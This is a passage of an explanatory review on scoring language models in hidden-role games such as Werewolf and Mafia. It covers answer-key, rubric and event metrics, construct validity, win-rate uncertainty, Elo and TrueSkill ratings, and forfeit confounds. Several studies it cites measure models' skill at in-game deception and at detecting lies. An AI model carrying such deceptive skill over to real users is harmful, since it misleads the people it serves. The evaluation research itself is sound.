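# Evaluating the social reasoning of language models: scores for separate abilities versus game results

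## What can be measured when a language model plays a hidden-role game?

In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, players secretly belong to different sides and must work out, or conceal, who belongs to which. Examples include Werewolf, Avalon and Spyfall. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games, usually against other models, to test social reasoning, meaning the ability to read other players' intentions, persuade them, lie, and notice lies. A finished game produces a winner, a transcript and a log of every vote and night action, and researchers have based scores on all three. Outcome-based evaluation uses only the final result. Other studies use dimension scores, which rate named abilities separately, such as persuasion or deception reasoning. The two approaches can rate the same player very differently, which is easiest to see in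 a game small enough to follow vote by vote.

### Werewolf, and one short game

Most of this research uses Werewolf, also known as Mafia, in which a moderator secretly deals each player a role. In the seven-player rules of *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), two players are werewolves, who know each other. The village consists of a seer, a guard and three ordinary villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role. Each night, the werewolves choose one player to kill, the seer learns which side one player belongs to, and the guard protects one player from the attack. Each day, the survivors accuse and defend one another in open discussion, then vote, and whoever gets the most votes is eliminated. The village wins when both werewolves have been eliminated, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the living members of the village.

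A side is a team that wins or loses together, and a role is one player's part in it. Details of the game vary between studies. The version in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a tournament platform for language models, has eight players, uses a doctor instead of the guard, and reveals the role of anyone who leaves the game.

In an invented game under the seven-player rules, a language model is an ordinary villager, and players' roles stay secret after they die. The other six players are people. Ben and Eva are the werewolves, Gita is the seer, Dan is the guard, and Cleo and Finn are ordinary villagers.

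On the first night, the werewolves kill Gita, the seer, before she can tell anyone what she learned. The next morning, Ben begins by saying he trusts Cleo most, and Cleo asks why he is so keen to make friends. Ben later announces that he is the seer, that he checked Cleo overnight, and that she is a werewolf. The model points out that a seer who already knew this would probably not have begun the day by vouching for her, and asks the others to vote for Ben. Dan and Finn answer that nobody else has claimed to be the seer. Ben, Eva, Dan and Finn vote for Cleo, which eliminates her, while Cleo and the model vote for Ben. That night, Dan guards Ben, believing he is the seer, and the werewolves kill the model. The werewolves win because two of them remain against two villagers.

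### What each kind of score would record

The model saw through Ben and Finn did not, but the game result is a loss for both. Survival time, another common measure, ranks Finn above the model because he was still alive at the end. Eva won while saying almost nothing. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier measures for this reason, because strong teammates can win the game for a player who makes bad decisions, and a werewolf can hide by repeating what the villagers say while contributing little.

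Dimension scores are meant to capture what the game result leaves out. "Rated dimensions" is a loose name for them, because they come from three different techniques and only one involves a rater.

An answer-key item stops the game at one decision and asks a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was fixed in advance. In the invented game, an item could stop just after Ben's announcement, show the model everything that has happened in public so far, and ask what an ordinary villager should do. The options might be to vote out Cleo on the seer's word, to abstain for a day, to make a rival claim to be the seer, or to challenge Ben over his earlier praise of Cleo, which is the correct answer. Scoring only requires comparing the letter the model chose with the correct one, and the model never has to play a game. WereAlign, which Song and colleagues built from televised human games, uses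 this method to score five abilities separately, including persuasion and deception reasoning, without a person or a judge model grading the answers. A correct answer is evidence that the model can recognise the good move in a list, but not that it would have thought of the move unprompted or put it well.

A rubric rating is a grade that a person, or a second language model acting as judge, gives by written criteria. A rater might give the villager's speech five out of five for logical consistency. Persuasiveness is harder to rate because it can reasonably mean either the quality of an argument or its effect. One rater might give the speech a four because it should have convinced a sensible listener, while another gives it a two because Dan and Finn ignored it. Unless the rubric defines the term, the average of three measures neither the argument's quality nor its effect.

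An event metric comes out of the game log by a fixed rule, with no judgement at scoring time. For the village side a natural one is the share of votes that land on a real werewolf. The model cast one vote and it hit, so its score is 100%. The village as a whole cast four votes and hit with two, or 50%, against the 40% one would expect from random choice among five other players, two of them werewolves. One day's voting is far too little to mean anything, but over many games the figure can separate models. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, a suite of 22 social games, report 77% for GPT-5-mini as a villager and 16% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, where random voting gives 43%. (Most models in this literature date from 2025 or earlier, so numbers like these are a guide to how the metric behaves and a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.)

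Influence can be measured by counting the votes that a player's speech changed. The villager's speech probably changed none, since only Cleo also voted for Ben, and Cleo, whom Ben had accused, would probably have done so anyway. The log isn't enough to confirm this, because nobody knows how the others would have voted had the model kept quiet. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, avoid this problem in Avalon, where players approve or reject teams for a series of missions and hidden traitors try to get onto those teams. The other players vote once without the tested model's message and again after reading it, and the change in their votes is a measure of influence. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) applies the same method to beliefs by comparing how observing models regard both the accuser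 and the accused before and after an accusation in Werewolf.

### When a score deserves its name

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is named after.

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong ability. For example, a teacher sets an arithmetic test made up of long word problems. One pupil gets 55% in March and 56% on a similar test in April, and the rest of the class is just as steady, so the test is reliable. But this pupil may add perfectly well and read slowly, in which case the 55% mostly reflects reading. To find out, the teacher compares the class's marks with their marks on two other tests. A page of bare sums should put the pupils in much the same order, since both tests are meant to measure arithmetic, and this agreement is convergent evidence. Marks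 on a reading test should agree less closely, and that gap is discriminant evidence. If the word-problem marks follow the reading marks more closely than the marks for sums, the test should not be called an arithmetic test.

The winner of a Werewolf game is clear, but the result is unreliable. If the same seven players replayed the invented game with the same roles, Finn might believe the model and the village might win. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives this variance as the reason for not treating win rate as the only criterion of success, and adds measures such as how often an agent's top suspect really is a werewolf. Playing more games makes the win rate steadier, but doesn't make it a valid measure of persuasion.

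Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They break a benchmark down into the phenomenon, a task used to test it, a metric, and the claim drawn from the result. In Werewolf, the phenomenon might be lie detection, the task playing on the village side, the metric the share of the model's votes that go to werewolves, and the claim "this model can tell when people are lying". The votes can be counted perfectly and still not measure lie detection, for instance if the model just votes with the majority and the majority happens to be right. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users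 care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark.

Naming a dimension after an ability from the research literature is not enough to close that gap. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue, acknowledges that earlier work on AI deception motivated its criteria but does not validate them as measures of deception. Counting everything a werewolf says as a lie would not work either, because a werewolf can also say true things, such as who died the night before.

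In SocialGym, He and colleagues make the convergent and discriminant comparison for two games. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word and have to hint at it without giving it away; in Spyfall, all players but the spy know a secret location. They measured how often each of ten models kept the secret and compared the resulting ranking with rankings on outside tests. The correlations with FANToM, which tests reasoning about what the characters in a conversation know, were 0.85 for Chameleon and 0.91 for Spyfall. With PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information is inappropriate, they were 0.76 and 0.65. With two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. Higher correlations with the first two tests are what one would expect if the count measures discretion, but with only ten models each correlation is rough,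 and 0.51 is not far below 0.65.

### From a score to a claim

Researchers usually run such tests to support a claim about what the model can do outside the game, such as persuade people, spot a liar, be a good teammate or deceive well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, for example, present Werewolf as a safe setting for testing a model's ability to deceive and its robustness against bad actors.

It is easier to show that a model wins than to show that it has a particular ability. Results from enough games, with the opponents and rules on record, are sufficient evidence of winning. To support a claim about one ability, an evaluator also has to rule out the many other things that could have produced the same results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a final win or loss mixes together the inference of hidden roles, public communication, the coordination of votes and the responses of everyone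 else. They separate social reading, which is working out hidden roles from what others say and do, from social influence, which is changing what others believe and decide. The villager in the invented game had social reading but lacked social influence, and an observer could not work out which was missing from any number of such losses.

So the evidence has to fit the claim:

- For lie detection, one needs the model's judgements about individual players, checked against the truth. Honest players have to be in the sample, because a model that distrusts everyone will catch every liar.
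- For persuasion, one needs a change in the listeners.
- Deception needs a change too, toward a false belief, and it also needs some variety of listeners. Ben's lie succeeded, but it contained a contradiction that the model caught at once, and Dan and Finn might have believed anybody.

Of these claims, only the claim that a model is a good teammate can get fairly direct support from game results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate how a team's average win rate changes when one model replaces another, and average this change over the teams in their data. A model that improves most of the teams it joins is a good teammate in the sense that matters to the team. But the estimate doesn't show why the teams improve. The reason could be sharp deduction, a persuasive manner or a willingness to follow a sensible majority, and these would carry over quite differently to work outside the game.

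### From win rates to combined measurement

Studies in 2023 and 2024 mostly reported game results. Kim, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game*, found that researchers most often measured win rate and the number of rounds survived, although some teams also had people or an auxiliary model grade what players said. In response, Kim and colleagues introduced event metrics for a variant of Spyfall, and Song and colleagues introduced their answer key in 2025. Several groups used more than one approach in 2026. For example, He and colleagues reported results, judge-model ratings and event metrics for the same set of games, and Zhang and colleagues tracked reading and influence alongside win rate while they trained models to play.

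These comparisons have produced conflicting results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues computed several event metrics on 31,472 games of Werewolf and concluded that they were too uninformative, and occasionally too misleading, to stand in for overall performance. Measures of voting accuracy, for example, barely differed between models. But He and colleagues found wide differences on a similar measure. The choice of models may partly explain the disagreement, since the Game Arena pool consisted of eight fairly strong models, while the SocialGym pool included models small enough to vote worse than chance.

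## How is a game result turned into a win rate or a rating?

A game of Werewolf produces one winning side. To build a leaderboard from many such results, the organiser has to decide which model sits in which seat, against which opponents, and how many times. These decisions affect the final numbers considerably.

### Who sits where

The simplest arrangement is to have one model play a whole side. Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, ran a Werewolf tournament for seven models this way. In each six-player game, one model played both werewolves and another played all four villagers. Each side's result belongs to one model, so nobody has to divide the credit. But the teammates are copies of each other, so a trick that fools one will often fool the rest, and they may find each other's arguments unusually easy to accept. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model plays alongside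 other models.

Game Arena puts different models on the same team, which is closer to how people play, but it takes many more games for luck with teammates to average out.

In self-play, one model takes every seat on both sides, so its overall win rate is always 50%. Self-play therefore can't rank models, but it can show whether the rules favour one side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats for 500 games under each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73% of games. The seer could reveal her role at once and the doctor could protect her every night, which left the werewolves with no good response. The researchers then barred doctors from protecting themselves or protecting the same player two nights in a row, changed tied votes so that they eliminated nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. With these changes, the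 village's win rate fell to 57%.

That figure depends on Gemini 3 Pro as well as the rules, because a game's balance can change with the model playing it. In SocialGym's version of Werewolf, the werewolves win 37% of games when GPT-5-mini plays against itself and 90% when Gemma3-12B does, as He and colleagues report.

A plain win rate is misleading when the rules favor one side. Under the rules where the village wins 73% of games, a player of average skill in a random seat would be on the village side three times in four and would win about 62% of games, so a 60% win rate would be slightly below average. A model that happened to get more werewolf seats than its rivals would look worse than it was.

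The usual remedy is to have the models swap sides. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes many matches between AI models of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf in which every player's role has a special power and the good team has to execute a Demon. On Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for the same game, each pair of models plays mirrored games so that both models play on each team. In May 2026, its top two models were close overall, but Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil.

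A model's win rate depends on its opponents at least as much as on the side it plays. In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against the other models, but 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the village. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who the opponents were. A round robin addresses this by having every model play every other model equally often.

### How many games are enough?

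Suppose a model wins 15 games out of 30. Its observed win rate is 50%, but the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 33% to 67%. (Intervals built this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of such experiments.) So the model might really win anywhere from half as often as it loses to twice as often. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes about four times as many games.

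Comparing two models is harder, because both win rates are uncertain. Suppose one player truly wins 50% of games and another 55%, against the same opposition. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and they call a difference detected if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The number of games each player needs is then roughly

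(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% thresholds, 0.25 is the variance of a single game between well-matched players, and 0.05 is the difference in win rate. Large differences are much cheaper to find: 50% against 70% takes only about 90 games each. It also helps to have the two models play each other. If one of them wins 55% of those games, with sides swapped, about 780 games are enough to show that it is better.

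Published studies have often played far fewer games. Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025), in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, played 30 for each setting. They tested agents that switch between supporting likely allies and attacking likely opponents, while the other side kept a fixed baseline method. With GPT-4o-mini, the werewolves won 12 games (40%) with the baseline method and 18 (60%) with the new one. If both methods were equally good and each won half its games on average, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15% of the time. The new method also gave the werewolves their best win rate with a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may well help, but the evidence is weaker than Nakamori and colleagues suggest when they call it "highly effective". They also discuss why explicit guesses about other players' roles made the villagers do worse, but one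 of the two comparisons behind that discussion differs by only two wins, 22 against 24.

In the Foaster tournament, each pair of models played ten games, split evenly between the sides. If one model beats another 7–3, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 40% to 89%, so it could still be the weaker model. The overall ranking is more reliable than any single pairing because each model played 60 games. The table gives the interval around a 50% win rate for the numbers of games that some typical figures are based on.

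| Figure | Games | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, Foaster | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| One model on one side of one hidden-role game, He and colleagues | 27 | 32% to 68% |
| One setting, Nakamori and colleagues | 30 | 33% to 67% |
| One set of rules in self-play, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 500 | 46% to 54% |

Cost is one reason for the small numbers. Foaster says even its simple version of the game is expensive to run, because every player rereads a growing conversation before each turn.

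### From wins to ratings

A rating combines results against opponents of different strength into one number per player. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that player i beats player j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

GPT-5-mini has an overall rating of 1122 in SocialGym, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, has 922. The exponent is (922 − 1122)/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.32, so GPT-5-mini should win 1/1.32, or 76%, of their encounters. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The difference between winning 50% and 55% against the same opponent, which took 1,570 games to detect, corresponds to only about 35 rating points.

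There are two common ways to calculate the ratings. Chess federations update them after each game, moving a player up or down by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a constant of 32, GPT-5-mini would gain about 8 points for beating Qwen3-1.7B and lose about 24 for losing to it. The other method, the Bradley–Terry model, uses the same formula for the chance of winning but takes all the results at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable. He et al. chose this method because the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings, and because six games per pair are too few for ratings updated after each game to settle.

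Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so each leaderboard sets its own reference point. SocialGym sets the average model at 1000 and Clocktower Radio at 1500, while Game Arena puts the weakest model at 0. A rating of 1300 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1300 on another. Adding a player with known behaviour makes the scale easier to interpret. He et al. added a player that picks its moves at random. In the hidden-role games, the median model rated 205 points above this player, which corresponds to beating it about three times in four.

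A rating is only as certain as the game results it is based on. Kimi K2.6 led Clocktower Radio in May with 1747 ± 105 points after 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 1743 ± 101 after 26. The 4-point gap is much smaller than either margin of error, so these ratings don't show which model is better.

The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough. If A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for such cycles among the eight models in their Werewolf data and found none in the full set of 31,472 games. In samples of only 1,000 of those games, they found about two cycles per sample on average. Those cycles were presumably noise, but someone running a small tournament could easily mistake them for a model's real advantage against a particular opponent.

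He and colleagues tested the assumption differently, by comparing actual results with what the ratings predict. The ratings predict that GPT-4o, rated 1066, would win 42% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini, and it won 38%. In 21 of 25 such checks, against stronger, similar and weaker opponents, the prediction was within two percentage points of the actual result. So a single rating per model predicts results reasonably well for this pool, at least when they are averaged over many games.

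TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for online gaming, extends the idea to teams and keeps two numbers for each player. The mean is the best current guess at the player's skill, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that guess is. By default, a newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. If two newcomers play a game that can't end in a draw, the winner's mean rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to about 7.2. As a player's standard deviation shrinks, new results move the mean less. Leaderboards often rank players by the mean minus three standard deviations, so that a newcomer can't reach the top with a few lucky wins.

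In a team game, TrueSkill adds up the skills of each side's members and compares the totals. After the result, it makes the largest changes to the skill estimates that were most uncertain. It can therefore rate individuals who never play alone, which suits mixed teams in Werewolf. But a sum is a crude description of a werewolf pair when one partner lies well and the other exposes them both, and the standard version doesn't adjust for one side being easier to win with.

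### SocialGym's tournament

SocialGym, by He and colleagues, is the fullest example of a rating tournament for social games. Ten models played 4,588 complete games of 22 kinds. Six kinds are hidden-role games, and the others include matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining and trading games, bluffing games, and games of open alliances such as Survivor. Models get plain win rates in the four games that reward cooperation or coordination, and ratings in the other 18.

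In the hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on a side. Each pair of models plays six episodes of each game, with each model playing each side three times, so each model plays 54 episodes, 27 on each side. In games where everyone plays alone, each seat goes to a different model. No model plays itself in the main tournament.

GPT-5-mini ranked first overall, GPT-4o second and Qwen3-1.7B last. But Qwen3-1.7B ranked first in three games: Sheriff of Nottingham, which is about smuggling and bribery; Insider, in which one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess; and the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular option. He and colleagues conclude that each game tests a different ability, though the ability that wins at Insider may not be a social one.

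To measure how much the rankings depend on luck, they randomly split the episodes into two halves, fitted ratings to each half, and compared the two rankings. The split-half reliability, corrected for the smaller amount of data in each half, is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Family of games | Rated games | Split-half reliability | Correlation with overall ranking |
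|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Matrix games | 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Open alliances | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| All rated games | 18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The two least reliable families have only two rated games each, but low reliability can't fully explain why the rankings differ. If the economic ranking were just the overall ranking with noise added, the correlation between them should be about 0.82, but it is 0.04. The models that do well in Werewolf and similar games are different from the ones that do well at bargaining and trading.

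SocialGym also rates each side of a hidden-role game separately, which shows differences that a single rating would hide. In Resistance, the game that Avalon is based on, the hidden traitors are called Spies and the majority is the Resistance. GPT-5-mini has a rating of 1296 on the Resistance side, the highest of the ten models, but only 1076 as a Spy, which is near the middle. Qwen2.5-3B is stronger as a Spy, with a rating of 1050 compared with 603 on the Resistance side. These gaps don't come from the rules, because the two sides are evenly matched when everyone plays at random.

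Each of these side ratings comes from only 27 games, which by a rough calculation leaves an uncertainty of well over 100 points in either direction. GPT-5-mini's true gap could therefore be much smaller than the measured 220 points. Qwen2.5-3B's gap of 447 points is harder to explain by chance.

The intervals that He and colleagues attach to their ratings are probably too narrow for team games. A Resistance game has three players against two and is counted as six results, one for each pair of opponents. All six are the same because a side wins or loses together, but the method for computing intervals treats them as six separate pieces of evidence. The split-half figures avoid this problem because all the results from an episode go into the same half.

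### Werewolf in Game Arena

Game Arena handles unequal roles differently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculate how often each model wins in each role, then imagine a contest between three players. Two players each pick a model, aiming for the higher win rate in a role picked by the third, who aims to make the gap between the two models as large as possible. The solution to this contest gives more weight to roles that separate the models well than to roles in which they all do about equally well. Of the possible solutions, the researchers use the one that spreads the weight most widely, so that noisy results in one role can't decide the ranking. A model's "equilibrium rating" is its average advantage across the opponents and roles that this solution selects.

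In the September 2026 report, Gemini 3 Pro leads with a rating of 0.10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at −0.36%, GPT-5.2 at −1.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 at −1.31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 come next, and GPT-5 mini is last at −6.78%. Elo and OpenSkill, an open-source rating system similar to TrueSkill, gave roughly the same order but separated the top models less clearly. Even with 31,472 games, the intervals overlap for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

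The latest dated public leaderboard, from 22 January 2026, is in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* and has the same two Gemini models on top. All eight models in the September report date from 2025, so these standings don't show which model available in December 2026 plays Werewolf best.

Gemini 3 Pro is rated 151 Elo points above GPT-5 mini in Werewolf, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. In Game Arena's chess tournament, the gap between them is 800 points, or about 99%. Gemini 3 Pro may have a bigger advantage at chess, but team play could also narrow the gap in Werewolf. A chess player makes every move for one side, while a Werewolf player holds one of eight seats and can lose through a teammate's mistake. A small rating gap in a mixed-team tournament therefore doesn't show that two models are nearly equal in skill.

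### The case for counting results

The main argument for using game results is that the rules decide them, so the preferences of a human or model judge can't change who won a game of Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that people and judge models apply inconsistent standards and tend to prefer long or flattering answers. He and colleagues mention that a judge model may also favour its own writing and be sensitive to the order in which it reads the answers. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena, makes the same argument against leaderboards that rely on human votes.

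Games have practical advantages too. A fixed set of questions can leak into a model's training data, and it stops distinguishing between models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly. In a game, the opponents improve as models do, so the test gets harder without anyone rewriting it. According to He and colleagues, developers could also use game results as a training signal, since a program can compute them without a judge. They found that a judge model's scores ranked the ten models almost exactly as the game ratings did, and took this as a reason to do without the judge.

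The argument is convincing for a single game, but a leaderboard also depends on decisions that another organiser could reasonably have made differently. The rule changes in Game Arena moved the village's win rate by 17 percentage points, and hidden-role games supply 43% of the rated episodes behind SocialGym's overall ranking. Giving all five of SocialGym's game families equal weight, however, produces nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. Both groups have released their code and game data, so anyone who prefers other weights can recompute the ratings.

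## When does winning fail to show social skill?

A model can reach the top of a leaderboard for a social game without much social skill. It may have good teammates, face weak opponents, play the easier side more often than its rivals, or win by forfeit when opponents break the rules. It may also win by a method that hardly involves working out what other players are thinking or persuading them. Better tournament design fixes only some of these problems.

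### Credit shared with teammates

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, built a version of Mafia small enough to show how one player's result depends on the others. Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote once on whom to arrest. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso. The mafioso and the detective normally vote to arrest each other, so the surviving villager's vote decides the game.

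In one of these games, GPT-5 Mini played both the mafioso and the detective, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the villager. The detective named the mafioso in its first message. The villager replied that it was leaning toward believing the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective. Claude Sonnet 4's vote gave GPT-5 Mini a win as the mafioso and a loss as the detective.

Costa and Vicente describe the mafia's chance of winning, p, with one number for each player:

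ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If d is larger than m by 1, the mafia wins 50% of games when v is 0, 27% when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. The same detective could therefore win 50% or 88% of games, depending only on the villager.

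They estimated these numbers for ten models from 14,000 games. The predicted win rates for combinations of models left out of the fitting were typically off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 18 for always guessing 50%. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 50.6%, about the same as random voting. But every combination they tested had the same model in at least two roles, so it's unclear how well the formula works for three different models. It's also misleading to read v as skill at detecting lies, because a higher v makes the villager wrong more often when the mafioso is the better speaker.

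Full-size games have too many players for such a simple formula. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried rating pairs of models as units in their eight-player Werewolf data, but the results were too close to rank with confidence. Replacing one team member at a time worked better. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team in every role, whereas the effect of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on the model it replaced. The researchers still list how to divide credit fairly as an open question.

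Even a large change in one side's win rate may not come from that side's players. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* describes a nine-player Werewolf experiment in which agents received running estimates of everyone's role. The village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% across 200 matched pairs of games. But giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the village more than giving them only to the village. The agents' actions agreed with the estimates just 21% of the time, and the cause of the improvement remains unknown. A reader who saw only the win rate would probably have concluded that the villagers had become better at deduction.

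Another approach is to examine individual decisions. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) question copies of the agents about hidden roles after each public message, so the questions don't affect the game. Their tool can also restart a game from a saved position. By replaying a position many times with and without one player's message, a researcher could estimate how much that message helped the team. This would need many extra games for every message studied.

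### Opponents who break the rules

Game programs accept only legal moves in a fixed format, and language models often fail to produce them. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) audited how much this affected a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The competition attracted 944 agents from 76 teams, and the released data cover 29,571 games. An agent is usually a language model plus the prompts, memory and code its team built around it. One division allowed only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

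The first of the four games, Secret Mafia, has two Mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. In Codenames, one member of each team gives one-word clues to help a partner find the team's words on a board. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. In the fourth game, a three-player Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, players chat and then choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. The table covers the final stage, for which the organisers reset all ratings.

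| Game | Games played | Games with an error | Effect of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the program corrects invalid doctor and detective actions |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue forfeits the game at once |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | Two in a row forfeit the game |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The program changes it to "cooperate" |

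In Secret Mafia, an agent can rise in the ranking by making legal moves while others fail, often before anyone has had much chance to deceive or detect deception. Wang and colleagues call this an error-survival confound. The top-ranked small agent, from the team RLGaming, caused errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129. Of those 129, 61 ended in an opponent's forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12.

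The audit counts how often errors occurred but doesn't show how many wins they decided. Other players forfeited in 53 games involving the fifth-placed agent, Phoenix, yet Phoenix won only 18 games in total. Phoenix therefore often failed to win even when another player forfeited, perhaps because that player was sometimes on its side. Phoenix erred in 111 of 132 games, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the four agents above. Errors explain less about the order of those four. Odyssean's agent caused no errors and came third, winning 46% of its games compared with RLGaming's 73%. Something other than legal moves separated these two agents, and it may have been social skill, but the ranking can't confirm that.

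Errors seem to have affected the top three small agents much less in Colonel Blotto. They caused none in 446 games, and their opponents caused only six. The fourth agent, Corleone, won about 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of those wins were forfeits. These seem to have come from a single opponent, Odyssean's Blotto agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games, exactly the total number of forfeits that the other four agents benefited from. Corleone won about two of the 112 games it played to the end.

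The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly an artefact of the automatic correction. A player who defects earns 5 points if the opponent cooperates, but only 1 if the opponent also defects. If the opponent tries to defect but gets the format wrong, the program records cooperation, which can be mistaken for trust, and the defector gains 4 extra points. Researchers could count these cases because the released transcripts include the original text of invalid moves.

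Wang and colleagues propose a warning rule for other tournaments. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median game that ends early stops before half its expected length, readers should treat the ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures. Secret Mafia clearly meets both conditions, while Codenames results reflect both strategic skill and the ability to follow the rules. The rule is a useful first check, but they suggested the thresholds after seeing these same four games, and nobody has shown that 30% is the right cut-off elsewhere. The rule also applies to each game as a whole, not to individual agents. Colonel Blotto easily avoids the warning, although nearly all of Corleone's wins were forfeits, and the Prisoner's Dilemma could never trigger it.

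The problem also occurs outside social games. In *ChessArena (2025)*, several models, including GPT-4.1, lost many chess games by forfeit even when the prompt listed the legal moves.

One remedy is to score rule-following and quality of play separately. *Clembench (2023)*, an early set of conversational games for language models, re-prompts the player after an invalid move, aborts the game if the player keeps failing, and scores the quality of play separately. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* applies the idea to about 38,000 matches in two-player games. One part of its statistical model predicts whether a match will end early through timeouts or repeated invalid moves, and the other predicts who wins if it doesn't. This gives each language model separate estimates of its reliability and its skill in valid games.

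Deleting the games with errors can create a new bias. In Game Arena's chess tournament, weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, when they were often already losing. Deleting those games would remove many of their likely defeats and make them look better. In Secret Mafia, the errors came earlier, and about half of all games had none. But deletion would leave almost no games for ranking the top small agents, because only one of the RLGaming agent's 130 games was free of errors.

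### Unequal sides

Suppose werewolves win 70% of games, and two equally skilled models play many games each. The first is a werewolf in 60% of its games, so its expected win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. The second is a werewolf in 40% of its games, so its expected win rate is 46%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from how often each model plays as a werewolf.

If a coin flip decides which side a model plays, the chance that it is a werewolf in at least 60% of its games is about 18% over 30 games, but only about 0.3% over 200. Swapping sides removes this source of luck.

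Correcting the results afterwards with a standard figure for the werewolves' advantage would be harder, because studies disagree on which side has the advantage. In *CaM-Wolf (2026)*, werewolves won notably more often with every model and prompting method. The paper attributes this partly to the werewolves' extra information and partly to the agents' difficulty in weighing incomplete and deceptive evidence. In *QUACK (2026)*, where a crew of Geese tries to eject hidden impostors called Ducks, the crew won between 63.3% and 93.3% of games depending on the setting. The paper calls these games well balanced, but the win rates seem too uneven for that description. An organiser therefore has to measure the advantage among the agents that are playing.

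For this purpose, Wang and colleagues calculate a role advantage for each agent m and role r:

A(m, r) = w(m, r) − w̄(m)

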